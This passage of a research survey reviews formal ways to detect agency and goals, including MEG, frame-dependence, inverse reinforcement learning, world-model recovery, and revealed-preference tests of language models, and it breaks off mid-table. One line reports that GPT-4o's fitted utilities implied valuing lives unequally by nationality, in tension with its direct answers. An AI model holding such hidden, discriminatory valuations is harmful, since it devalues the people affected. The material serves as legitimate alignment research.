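MEG does not require the system to use language, hold humanlike beliefs or learn during the test. But the investigator has to specify the system's possible actions, and how they are divided affects the score. Suppose someone lists one way of going left and ten ways of going right that differ only in gait. Choosing at random from this list means going right ten times in eleven. A mouse that always gets the cheese then scores 1.25 instead of 0.69, mostly because a random guess now rarely predicts its moves to the left. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes the same effect in a language model that chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases. The Boltzmann model gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91 per cent. People largely agree on what counts as one action for a mouse, but there may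 be no such agreement for a network with thousands of output signals.

The investigator also chooses the candidate goals. If the target leaves out what the system is steering toward, the score may be misleadingly low. If the target includes the system's own actions, every policy without randomness can get the maximum score, since some goal always fits it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model with the text it produces as the target.

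In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026) propose a measure that does not require candidate goals. It uses five statistical features of behaviour: uncertainty about the next action, resistance to distracting cues, influence of past actions, independence from any single event, and dependence on complex combinations of events. They want the measure to apply to any kind of agent, but they took the features from neuroscientific models of human intention and have not yet tested the measure on data. The perfect mouse gets the highest possible score from MEG, but because it responds to one cue in the same way every time, it has the profile that Pandžić and colleagues expect of a reflex.

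MEG's model of error also has a human origin. In the Boltzmann model, the relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other actions are available. Pitis traces this condition to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who used it in 1959 to model human choice. An ε-greedy system violates it. Given options worth 10, 9 and 0, the system picks the 9 as rarely as the 0, but without the 10, it picks the 9 nearly every time.

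This assumption makes no difference in the cheese example, because with two options only one mistake is possible. With three options it matters a great deal. A system that picks the 10 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the 9 scores 0.60. If it instead splits its mistakes evenly between the 9 and the 0, it scores 0.21, although an ε-greedy model would predict its behaviour 0.46 nats better than chance. A system that always picks the 9 scores 0.23. It is reasonable to expect people to make serious mistakes less often, since they tend to take more care when more is at stake. A machine with a faulty sensor or a loose connection may fail just as often when the stakes are high.

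The calculation also predicts the system's choices from how the environment actually works, not from how the system represents it. A mouse that always runs from the cheese may dislike cheese, or it may want cheese and misjudge which side the smell is coming from. Both mice score 0.69. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goal and world model.

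## A broken thermostat: why behaviour alone does not fix a goal

Behaviour can fail to determine a system's goal, even when the system is much simpler than a mouse. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that outputs 20 degrees whatever the room is like. One can say its goal is to output 20 degrees, and nothing it does will count against this. By the same reasoning, a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock.

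They conclude that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame. Rajcic and Søgaard reached a similar conclusion about goal-directedness.

### Is a frame arbitrary?

A frame consists of four choices, one for each condition of agency. The observer must decide where the system ends. Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in a person's hand can belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. The observer must also decide which causal variables to include, since these determine where an action seems to come from, as with Kenton and colleagues' thermometer.

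The third choice is a principle for separating meaningful goals from empty ones, which is needed because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. The last choice is which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A working thermostat turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one. It adapts if any change in output counts, but not if its rule has to change, since it always responds the same way to the same reading.

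Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that someone has to make them. Their own example of a broken thermostat is a good test of that claim. If the boundary is the thermostat's casing and the output is the signal it sends, the output never changes. The device therefore fails the fourth condition under even the most generous standard of adaptation, whatever goals an observer credits it with. Because agency requires all four conditions, the verdict on a particular system can stay the same even if each condition depends on the frame in general.

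A wider boundary might include the householder who notices the cold and buys a new thermostat. That larger system adapts, but it is a different system, so the two verdicts don't conflict. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and don't rest their argument on the boundary alone. Still, their conclusion is less cautious than their specific claims, which are that the verdict on goals varies for "nearly all" systems and the verdict on adaptation for "many".

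Abel and colleagues have no formula for converting a judgement about agency from one frame to another, as physics has for the speed of a passenger on a train. They also leave open how to choose a frame. One option they mention, in the spirit of Dennett, is to prefer frames that predict or explain more. If that works, choosing a frame is no more arbitrary than choosing a scientific model.

### A goal for every deterministic policy

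McGregor and colleagues give the point about empty goals a mathematical form by proving that every deterministic policy is the unique best one for some goal and environment. In their framework, a system exchanges inputs and outputs with an environment at every step. The environment also produces a success signal, which the system cannot see, and the goal is to bring about at least one success. The environment need not resemble the system's real surroundings. Without resource limits, only a deterministic policy can be the unique best.

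Suppose a system outputs 0 or 1 twice, where each 0 has an independent 1/2 chance of success and a 1 never succeeds. If the system outputs 0 both times, it fails only if both attempts fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4.

| Outputs | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 3/4 |
| 0, then 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, then 1 | 0 |
| A fair coin toss each time | 7/16 |

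The last figure is the average of the four above it, because a system that tosses coins follows each of the four sequences equally often. An average can't exceed its largest term, so a random policy may tie for best, but one of the deterministic policies it mixes always does at least as well. This proves one direction of the theorem.

For the other direction, the observer builds an environment around the policy. The policy "0, then 1" is the unique best if a 0 at the first step and a 1 at the second each bring success with probability 1/2. In an endless sequence, a system could make a mistake and still be certain to succeed eventually, because it has infinitely many chances, so in McGregor and colleagues' proof one wrong output removes all later chances. Until the first wrong output, each step brings success with probability 3/4, so a system that first errs at the third step fails with probability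 (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Only the faultless policy is therefore certain to succeed.

The broken thermostat is deterministic, so it is also uniquely optimal for something. An observer can say that it believes any output other than 20 would permanently ruin its chances of success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an attribution will rarely if ever help to explain a real agent, though their framework cannot yet rank one attribution above another. This attribution builds the whole policy into the environment, so the observer has to know what the system does before stating its goal. The theorem shows that a test is uninformative if it checks only whether some goal fits, but it does not rule out tests that restrict the goals and the environment in advance, as Orseau and colleagues' grid does.

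### A driver without a memory

Real systems have limited memory and computing power, and the theorem can fail if these limits exclude some deterministic policies. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who must leave a motorway at the second exit. All the exits look the same, and the driver cannot remember passing any, so a driver who follows a deterministic policy either never leaves or leaves too early. If the driver instead continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of success is p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so the only optimal policy without memory is to toss a fair coin at each exit.

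Limits of this kind don't by themselves narrow down the goal. A policy that is best for a goal overall is also best for that goal within any smaller group of policies that contains it. Comparing a system only with others that share its limits can therefore add candidate goals but never remove one.

The driver also lacks a consistency that unlimited systems have. If an unlimited system's policy is optimal, an observer can attribute a belief to the system and keep updating it with a version of Bayes' rule, and the policy will remain optimal for the updated belief. The update assumes that the system has not yet succeeded, because its later actions matter only in that case. After the driver passes the first exit, the updated belief would be that the next exit is the right one. The best policy for that belief is to take the exit with certainty, but the driver tosses the coin again. McGregor and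 colleagues suspect that a better account of limited systems will eventually show which attributions are more natural.

### Three readings of a system that always picks A

Armstrong and Mindermann find a similar ambiguity when the environment is known and fixed. They separate a system's *reward function*, which assigns a number to each option, from its *planner*, the rule that turns rewards into a policy and includes all the system's biases. An observer cannot see either one. Suppose a system can pick A or B and always picks A.

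| Reading | Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and likes A | Pick the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational and dislikes A | Pick the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Wants nothing | Pick A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

All three readings predict the same behaviour. Every possible reward function fits that behaviour, because the planner in the last row ignores rewards. Watching for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the complete policy.

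The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the system's behalf. If rewards range from −1 to 1, a helper who supplies A will lose 2 points, the largest possible loss, when the system actually values A at −1 and B at 1. Supplying B risks the same loss if those values are reversed. Tossing a coin to choose cuts the worst expected loss to 1. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that no strategy can guarantee less than half the maximum loss.

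The ambiguity matters less for detecting agency. On the first two readings, the system's behaviour is organised around getting A, and the readings differ in whether the system likes A. MacDermott and colleagues' unsigned score does not distinguish these two cases. A test of goal-directedness needs to exclude the last reading, on which the system follows a fixed rule and has no goal.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

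When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function. For any pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. A few more instructions then turn the policy into any of the three readings in the table. Suppose the shortest pair that fits a person's behaviour takes 1,000 bits, and the extra instructions take 20. Each of the three readings then needs at most 1,020 bits, however complicated the person is.

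A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, because it would have to give the size of every bias in every situation. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, change how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Much of that information isn't in the behaviour, since people from different cultures judge rationality differently, and a person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. If the realistic account took 5,000 bits, a preference for short programs would overwhelmingly favour the empty readings. Armstrong and Mindermann state this part of their argument as a conjecture.

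They do prove that every account has a mirror image of almost the same length, made by reversing the planner and the sign of every reward, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. If each reversal adds one bit to the length, a preference for simplicity makes the original only four times as likely as its mirror image, and observing more behaviour never improves those odds. The proof assumes a programming language in which such reversals are short. Someone could design a language that expresses the favoured account in a single symbol, but they would have to decide in advance which account to favour.

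People still agree fairly well about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they cannot have learned from behaviour alone. Someone who watches a student fail an exam assumes that the student wanted to pass. This is sensible because students have similar needs to the observer and make similar mistakes. A robot that keeps driving into a wall might be failing to reach the other side, repeating a fixed movement or succeeding at something that involves the wall. An observer who picks the first explanation because a person would have wanted to get past is assuming that the robot wants what a person would want.

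### Reading beliefs from internal states

An observer who can look inside a system has more evidence than behaviour alone provides. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) proposes an *interpretation map*, which assigns each of a system's internal states a belief, meaning a probability distribution over some hidden fact. The observer chooses the map, but it must be consistent. Whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives for the old belief and that input.

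One of their examples is a counter that goes up by 1 for heads and down by 1 for tails. An observer can interpret it as working out whether a coin lands heads 75 per cent or 25 per cent of the time. Heads is three times as likely if the rate is 75 per cent, so each heads should triple the odds in favour of that rate and each tails should divide them by three. If a count of 0 stands for even odds, a count of k has to stand for odds of 3ᵏ to 1. A count of 2 then means 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. Another heads raises the odds to 27 to 1, so an interpretation that assigned odds of 10 to 1 to a count of 3 would be inconsistent.

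Some systems can be interpreted only trivially, as having a belief that never changes. If any input could take a system from any state to any other, every state would have to stand for the same belief. The same is true of a broken thermostat whose internal state never changes. A working thermostat that stores its latest sensor reading can be interpreted as having a changing belief, if the observer assumes that the sensor reveals whether the room is cold. Internal states therefore distinguish the two devices, even though the theorem about deterministic policies applies equally to both.

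The observer can still choose between interpretations. A machine that counts heads and tails separately supports at least two. After three heads and one tails, the two-coin interpretation gives odds of 9 to 1, while an interpretation that starts with every possible bias equally likely gives a two-thirds chance of heads on the next toss. Both are consistent, and nothing in the machine's dynamics favours either. If the attributed belief gives an input zero probability, Bayes' rule does not define an updated belief, so the machine may move to any state without contradicting the interpretation.

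In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals and actions. The observer describes a partially observable Markov decision process, including its hidden states and rewards. The system's internal states must stand for beliefs about the hidden state that update consistently, and its output must always be the best action given its current belief. Biehl and Virgo propose the term "agent" for a system together with such an interpretation.

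In the worked example, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of the first of two hidden states. The machine gives one output when the number is below 0.1188 and the other when it is higher. Suppose the number is 0. The machine's action then makes the two hidden states equally likely, and the next input is three times as likely in the second state as in the first. Bayes' rule gives a new probability of 1/4 for the first state, and the machine's update rule also moves the number to 0.25.

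The broken thermostat passes this test as well. An observer can attribute to it one unchanging belief and a reward for outputting 20, which makes its only output the best one. The machine never receives this reward, which exists only in the observer's interpretation. The definition also requires the best action, which excludes anti-rational systems, so it assumes an answer to the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

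Exact consistency is also a strict requirement. For machines with finitely many states, it depends on which state changes are possible, regardless of how likely they are. A fault that could put a machine into any state after any input would leave only trivial interpretations, even if it happened once in a billion steps. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that knowing a system's internal dynamics is a strong assumption. Their definition also excludes approximate reasoning, which would probably be enough to rule out most neural networks.

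### Comparing readings by experiment

Many readings of the same behaviour are possible, but some are better than others. To compare them, an observer can state each frame in full and use it to predict the result of a new test. "It keeps the room near 20 degrees" predicts what a working thermostat will do when someone opens a window, which a record of its past outputs can't do. For the broken thermostat, "it wants to output 20" and "it is stuck" give the same predictions, so the goal adds nothing. Stating the frame also lets other investigators check whether a result still holds with a different boundary or a longer list of goals.

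Observing an agent in new environments can rule out some goals. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of ambiguity. One is the choice of units and zero point for the rewards, which experiments cannot settle and do not need to. The other arises when an environment never forces the agent to choose between certain outcomes.

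They illustrate this with an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way. Moving the walls can show which. Suppose that when y is 4 steps away, the agent goes to y if x is 11 steps away but to x if x is 10 steps away. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 20 per cent, y must be worth between 0.8⁷ and 0.8⁶ of the value of x, which is about 21 to 26 per cent.

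If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, a short procedure recovers the whole reward function.

1. Offer choices between pairs of states and keep the winners, until only the best state remains. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst.
3. Change the odds of each gamble, halving the range of possible values each time, until the agent is close to indifferent.

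Each experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, it takes 21 rounds: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to settle the gambles.

An experimenter who can only build walls has less power. Amin and Singh simulated this on a 10-by-10 grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the value of some square by more than 5 on average. Their alternative is to choose each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to remove the ambiguity, and points out that this ambiguity remains if a person and a machine cooperate on only one task.

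All of this assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, and so has learned how each one works. Without that assumption, no experiment can rule out the mirror-image reading, because reversing both the planner and the rewards never changes what the system does. Experiments can still count against the fixed-rule reading. If A moves from the left-hand button to the right-hand one and the system follows it, the rule can no longer be "press left". An observer could replace it with "press whichever button gives A", but that rule already describes the behaviour by its outcome.

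Amin and Singh also note that no experiment can rule out a constant reward, since an agent that is indifferent to everything may behave in any way at all. For most agents, this is one of several possibilities, but a single comparison leaves it as the only one for the broken thermostat. Suppose the signal "20" leaves a room as it is, and any other signal switches it from warm to cold or from cold to warm. A system that preferred warmth would leave a warm room alone and switch a cold one. The broken thermostat sends "20" in both cases, so if it is optimal, it must value warm and cold equally. An observer could still attribute a goal to it only by counting its own output as an outcome, and would have to declare that choice as part of the frame.

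## Agents that accept instructions: recovering a world model from their choices

Amin and Singh's experimenter knows how the environment works and infers what the agent values. When an agent accepts instructions, the tester can choose the goal and infer how the environment works from the agent's choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible if the agent is sufficiently capable. A *world model* is information in a system that lets one predict how its surroundings respond to its actions. In this paper, it is a table that estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

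### Competence at many goals

The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the full state, and its policy assigns one action to each history and goal.

The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. The tester can combine these into sequences and join the sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repairs, each with the right result, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

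Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent is rational. They assume only that for every goal up to depth n,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest P(success) that any policy could achieve

where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. The tester can then estimate each probability p in the environment from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

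√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. If p is 0.7, a perfect agent needs to handle goals about 4,200 sub-goals deep to guarantee an error below 0.01. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate needs a depth of about 42,000 for the same guarantee.

### Finding where the choice switches

Suppose a robot tries to cross a patch of ice by driving right. It arrives with probability 0.7 and otherwise slides off somewhere else. The tester gives it one goal with two alternatives:

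- Move right first. Then, in ten tries at the ice, get across at most k times.
- Move left first. Then, in ten tries at the ice, get across more than k times.

After each try, the robot goes back to the start of the ice. It can always get back eventually, and the goal has no deadline, so its chance of success depends only on the ice. The first move commits it to one alternative, so the tester doesn't have to watch the rest.

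| k | Chance of at most k crossings | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Left |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Left |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Right |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Right |

A perfect robot moves left for every k up to 6 and right from k = 7 onwards. Richens and colleagues estimate p in two ways from this switching value of k and the number of tries, n. The first estimate, (k − ½)/n, gives 0.65. The second, k/n, gives 0.70 and is the one used for the general error bound. Ten tries make a goal of depth 21, because each try has two sub-goals and the first move adds one, so the bound is √(0.42/20), or about 0.14. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives the whole world model.

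An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but it won't be far off. At k = 6, moving right succeeds only 54 per cent as often as moving left, so a robot can make the mistake of moving right only if δ is at least 0.46. A robot with a δ of 0.5 could switch at k = 6, 7 or 8.

The procedure can miss rare events. If the robot got across only once in a hundred tries, "no crossings in ten tries" would succeed 90 per cent of the time, so a perfect robot would choose it, just as it would if crossing were impossible.

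The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that handles only one-step goals. To reach a square on its next move, such an agent needs to know which move is most likely to get there, but not how likely. It would make the same choice between chances of 0.7 and 0.3 as between 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that a tester can't narrow down any of the probabilities from this agent's choices, because the same choices would be optimal in a world where every action had identical effects, whatever those effects were. With ten tries at the ice, the best choice does depend on the probability itself.

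### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of the settings.

| Steps of experience | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 600 |
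|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The procedure still worked fairly well because their average failure rate was low. Longer goals hardly improved the results for the least experienced agents, presumably because most of the remaining error was in what those agents had learned.

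The experiments used simpler goals than the proof. The robot on the ice would choose between ten crossings in a row and k failures in a row. Ten crossings have a probability of 0.028, less than two failures (0.09) but slightly more than three (0.027). The robot therefore switches to the crossings at k = 3, and solving p¹⁰ = (1 − p)^2.5 gives an estimate of 0.72.

These agents planned with explicit world models they had built from experience. The results show that a tester can recover such a model from choices alone, but they don't test the theorem's more surprising claim that an agent trained without an explicit model must have learned one implicitly.

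### Random choices, hidden states and uneven ability

Many agents choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. With a random agent, the tester looks for the value of k at which the more probable first move changes. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and the tester learns nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker, with the error bound rising from 0.16 to 0.37 for ten tries at the ice and a δ of 0.2.

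The result for hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the ice and try to cross it, over and over, without knowing it has done so. With no deadline, wandering is as good as any other method. The agent only has to get its first move right, which requires knowing how likely a crossing is. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. Goals that refer to what the agent observes instead of the true states might also make it false, because an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could then be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

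Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals an agent must handle. Ten tries can produce 1,024 different sequences of crossings and failures, and the original goal lists each one separately. Choices between two sequences, such as a run of crossings and a run of failures, are enough to recover the model, and the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

Even so, the theorem assumes that the agent meets the same standard of competence on every goal up to a given depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent whose moves depend only on the current state and goal will miss any such standard once the goals are deep enough. They therefore check one transition at a time. In a maze of 625 squares, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on transitions that had passed the check, but often got stuck in loops when they put a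 pen and paper on transitions that had failed it. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, also argue for partial models, and prove that an agent has one if it can achieve a set of intended results across a range of tasks.

For this check, the tester must already know the true probability, from a simulator or from records. Lu and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can mislead. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. A tester who assumed competence could then recover that environment instead of the real one.

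### Predicting the agent somewhere else

Even if an agent has an accurate model of one environment, observers may not be able to predict what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that chooses whatever is best according to its own causal model. The paper assumes that this model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where observers have seen the agent act, and calls such an agent *grounded*. The observers know nothing else about the model.

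In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure affects the outcome, and 40 of every 100 patients have blood pressure at one particular level. Treatment 1 works for all 40 of these patients, and treatment 0 works for 20. Doctors want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will the system prefer?

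For the 40 patients who would have been at that level anyway, treatment 1 has an advantage of 20. Nobody has seen how the other 60 respond at that level. The system's model might imply that treatment 1 would work for all of them and treatment 0 for none, or the reverse. In the system's model, treatment 1's advantage could therefore be anything from 20 − 60 = −40 to 20 + 60 = +80 patients in 100. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that match all the data but differ in which treatment is better.

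In a case like this, observers can rule out a treatment only if its observed disadvantage exceeds the share of patients whose response is unknown. If 90 patients in 100 had already been at the new level, an advantage of 20 would have been enough to rule one out. Watching the system in several environments also narrows the range. But if the observers know only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, they can't rule out any decision.

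The range also widens if the system pursues something slightly different from the outcome that doctors measure. If the system's own criterion is met in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the measured outcome is good, the range becomes −64 to +82. If nobody knows how the two are related, the range is −100 to +100, so the data don't narrow down the system's preference at all. Anyone looking for an unknown goal in an unfamiliar system is in roughly this position at the start.

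Richens and colleagues note that the world model recovered by the switching procedure can show that two variables change together without showing which causes the other. An agent doesn't need this causal knowledge to pursue new goals in a familiar environment, but it does need it when the environment changes.

### What the procedure offers a search for agency

The theorem applies to any architecture, because the tester uses only the agent's first moves. Goals don't have to be given in language, since any signal can carry them. But the tester has to know which signal stands for which goal, and the signals have to be able to express goals such as "more than seven times in ten". That excludes most of the systems in the earlier tests, including bacteria, which take no instructions, and thermostats, whose dials can set only one temperature at a time. As in the earlier tests, someone must also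 decide what counts as a state, an action and a single step.

A system that responds erratically to the goals may have no world model, may have misread the instructions, or may know its surroundings well but plan badly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can underestimate what an agent of the last kind knows. As a partial safeguard, the tester can look at the whole series of choices. A perfect agent switches from left to right once as k increases. If a system switches back and forth many times, no single probability explains its choices, and the tester shouldn't use the first switch to estimate one.

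When the procedure works, it shows what an agent can predict, but not what it would pursue unasked. Two robots could respond identically to every instruction but behave differently when given none, with the first standing still and the second collecting batteries. The tester would recover the same world model from both. Finding the second robot's goal would require another kind of test, such as taking away the batteries it collects and watching what it does.

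An agent with a single fixed goal also reveals something about its environment, though much less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an observer who knows an agent's reward but initially knows nothing about how its environment works. Learning which policy is optimal gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 probabilities. The information comes from knowing that the policy is optimal, so a policy chosen at random would provide just as much if it happened to be optimal.

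Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form a world model takes inside an agent, and the theorem about instructions does not specify it either. A huge printed table listing the right move for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Anyone could work out from the table that the robot gets across the ice 70 per cent of the time, although no entry contains this figure and the table makes no predictions. Richens and colleagues state that their proof concerns a model encoded in the policy, whether or not the agent uses it to plan.

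Their standard is still much stricter than that of Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem, which people often cite as proof that every good controller contains a model. Richens and colleagues explain that the theorem shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, with the policy itself counted as the model. The broken thermostat, which always gives the same output, would therefore count as a model of its room.

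It is an open question whether a system that steers the world must have a world model as a separate internal part. A commenter on *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem* suggested black holes as a possible counterexample, since they pull distant matter into a small region without any model or planning. A neural network's internal activity must contain the information in its policy, and researchers use probes to look for it there, but it could be scattered across thousands of separate responses. An intervention could show whether the information is stored in one place or scattered. If the robot stores the 0.7 in one place and uses it for every decision, changing it to 0.2 should move the switch from 7 to 2 and also make the robot avoid the ice on other errands. Changing one entry in the printed table would alter only one choice.

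## Language models choosing between outcomes: revealed-preference tests

An agent that follows instructions can show what it knows about its surroundings without showing what it would pursue on its own. To learn what, if anything, a language model would pursue, researchers use a method from economics. They offer the model pairs of outcomes and record which one it picks.

### What transitivity adds

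Economists can't directly observe how much a shopper values tea, so they infer a preference for it when the shopper buys tea and coffee costs the same. They call this a *revealed preference*, as opposed to a *stated preference*, which a person only reports. A single choice is weak evidence because it always fits some ranking of the options. A large set of choices is more informative because it can be inconsistent with every ranking.

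The choices fit a ranking if they meet two conditions. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. They are *transitive* if the chooser prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, so a shopper who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk also prefers tea to milk. Each outcome can then be given a number, called its utility, so that the preferred outcome always has the higher one. Only the order matters at this stage, so the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent the shopper's preferences just as accurately as 100, 2 and 1.

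A shopper who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea has a *cycle* of preferences. If this shopper paid a penny for each swap to a preferred drink, three swaps would bring back the original drink and cost three pennies. Tossing a coin to decide each of the three pairs would give eight equally likely patterns, two of them cycles, so random choices should produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time.

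### Fitting utilities to a language model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this idea to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They presented two at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Economists would call these stated preferences, because the model's choice doesn't bring about either outcome.

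The researchers asked each question with the two outcomes in both orders and repeated it, usually ten times. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, they used an algorithm to select mainly pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons.

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues allowed for this with a *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who studied human judgements. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and assumes that the language model picks whichever outcome gets the higher draw:

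P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the probability of choosing the outcome with the higher mean is Φ(1/√2), or about 76 per cent. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reuses the method but fixes every variance at 1, so only the means need fitting.

The formula turns transitivity into a numerical prediction. Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak 76 per cent of the time, and a kayak over $10 just as often. If each option's utility has a variance of 1, the horse's mean utility is 2 higher than that of the $10, so the model should pick the horse over the money about 92 per cent of the time. If it did so only half the time, no set of utilities would fit all three results.

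Larger models' answers fitted a utility function better on every measure Mazeika and colleagues used. Their answers were more decisive, and the rate of preference cycles fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. Fitted utilities predicted answers to new comparisons more accurately, and the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results. Probes could also estimate the utilities from the larger models' internal activity almost as well as the fitting procedure did.

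Disturbingly, the fit to GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though its answers may contradict this when someone asks about the preference directly.

Two of the tests go beyond ranking. In one, researchers asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. In the other, researchers looked for outcomes that a model values as means to an end. Suppose a good result is worth 1 and a bad one 0. A situation that leads to the good result 70 per cent of the time should then be worth 0.7, and one that does so 20 per cent of the time should be worth 0.2. Larger models' utilities followed this pattern more closely, but the fit became much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities,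 such as hard work making promotion less likely.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". The result about means and ends would be the best evidence of goal-directedness, but it has a simpler explanation. People often write that hard work leads to promotion, and they speak well of both, so a model could rank them this way without being disposed to work for anything.

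### Will a model work for what it prefers?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these preferences affect anything besides the choices used to measure them. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, so the models were at least as consistent as the earlier work suggested.

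Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces in each of 8,400 pairs without knowing which outcome was attached to each piece.

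Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt, to check that the writing could improve and that the judges would notice.

| Difference between the prompts | Entry counted | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort or no appeal | Appeal for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
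| Harmful cause or no cause | Harmful cause | 40.5% |

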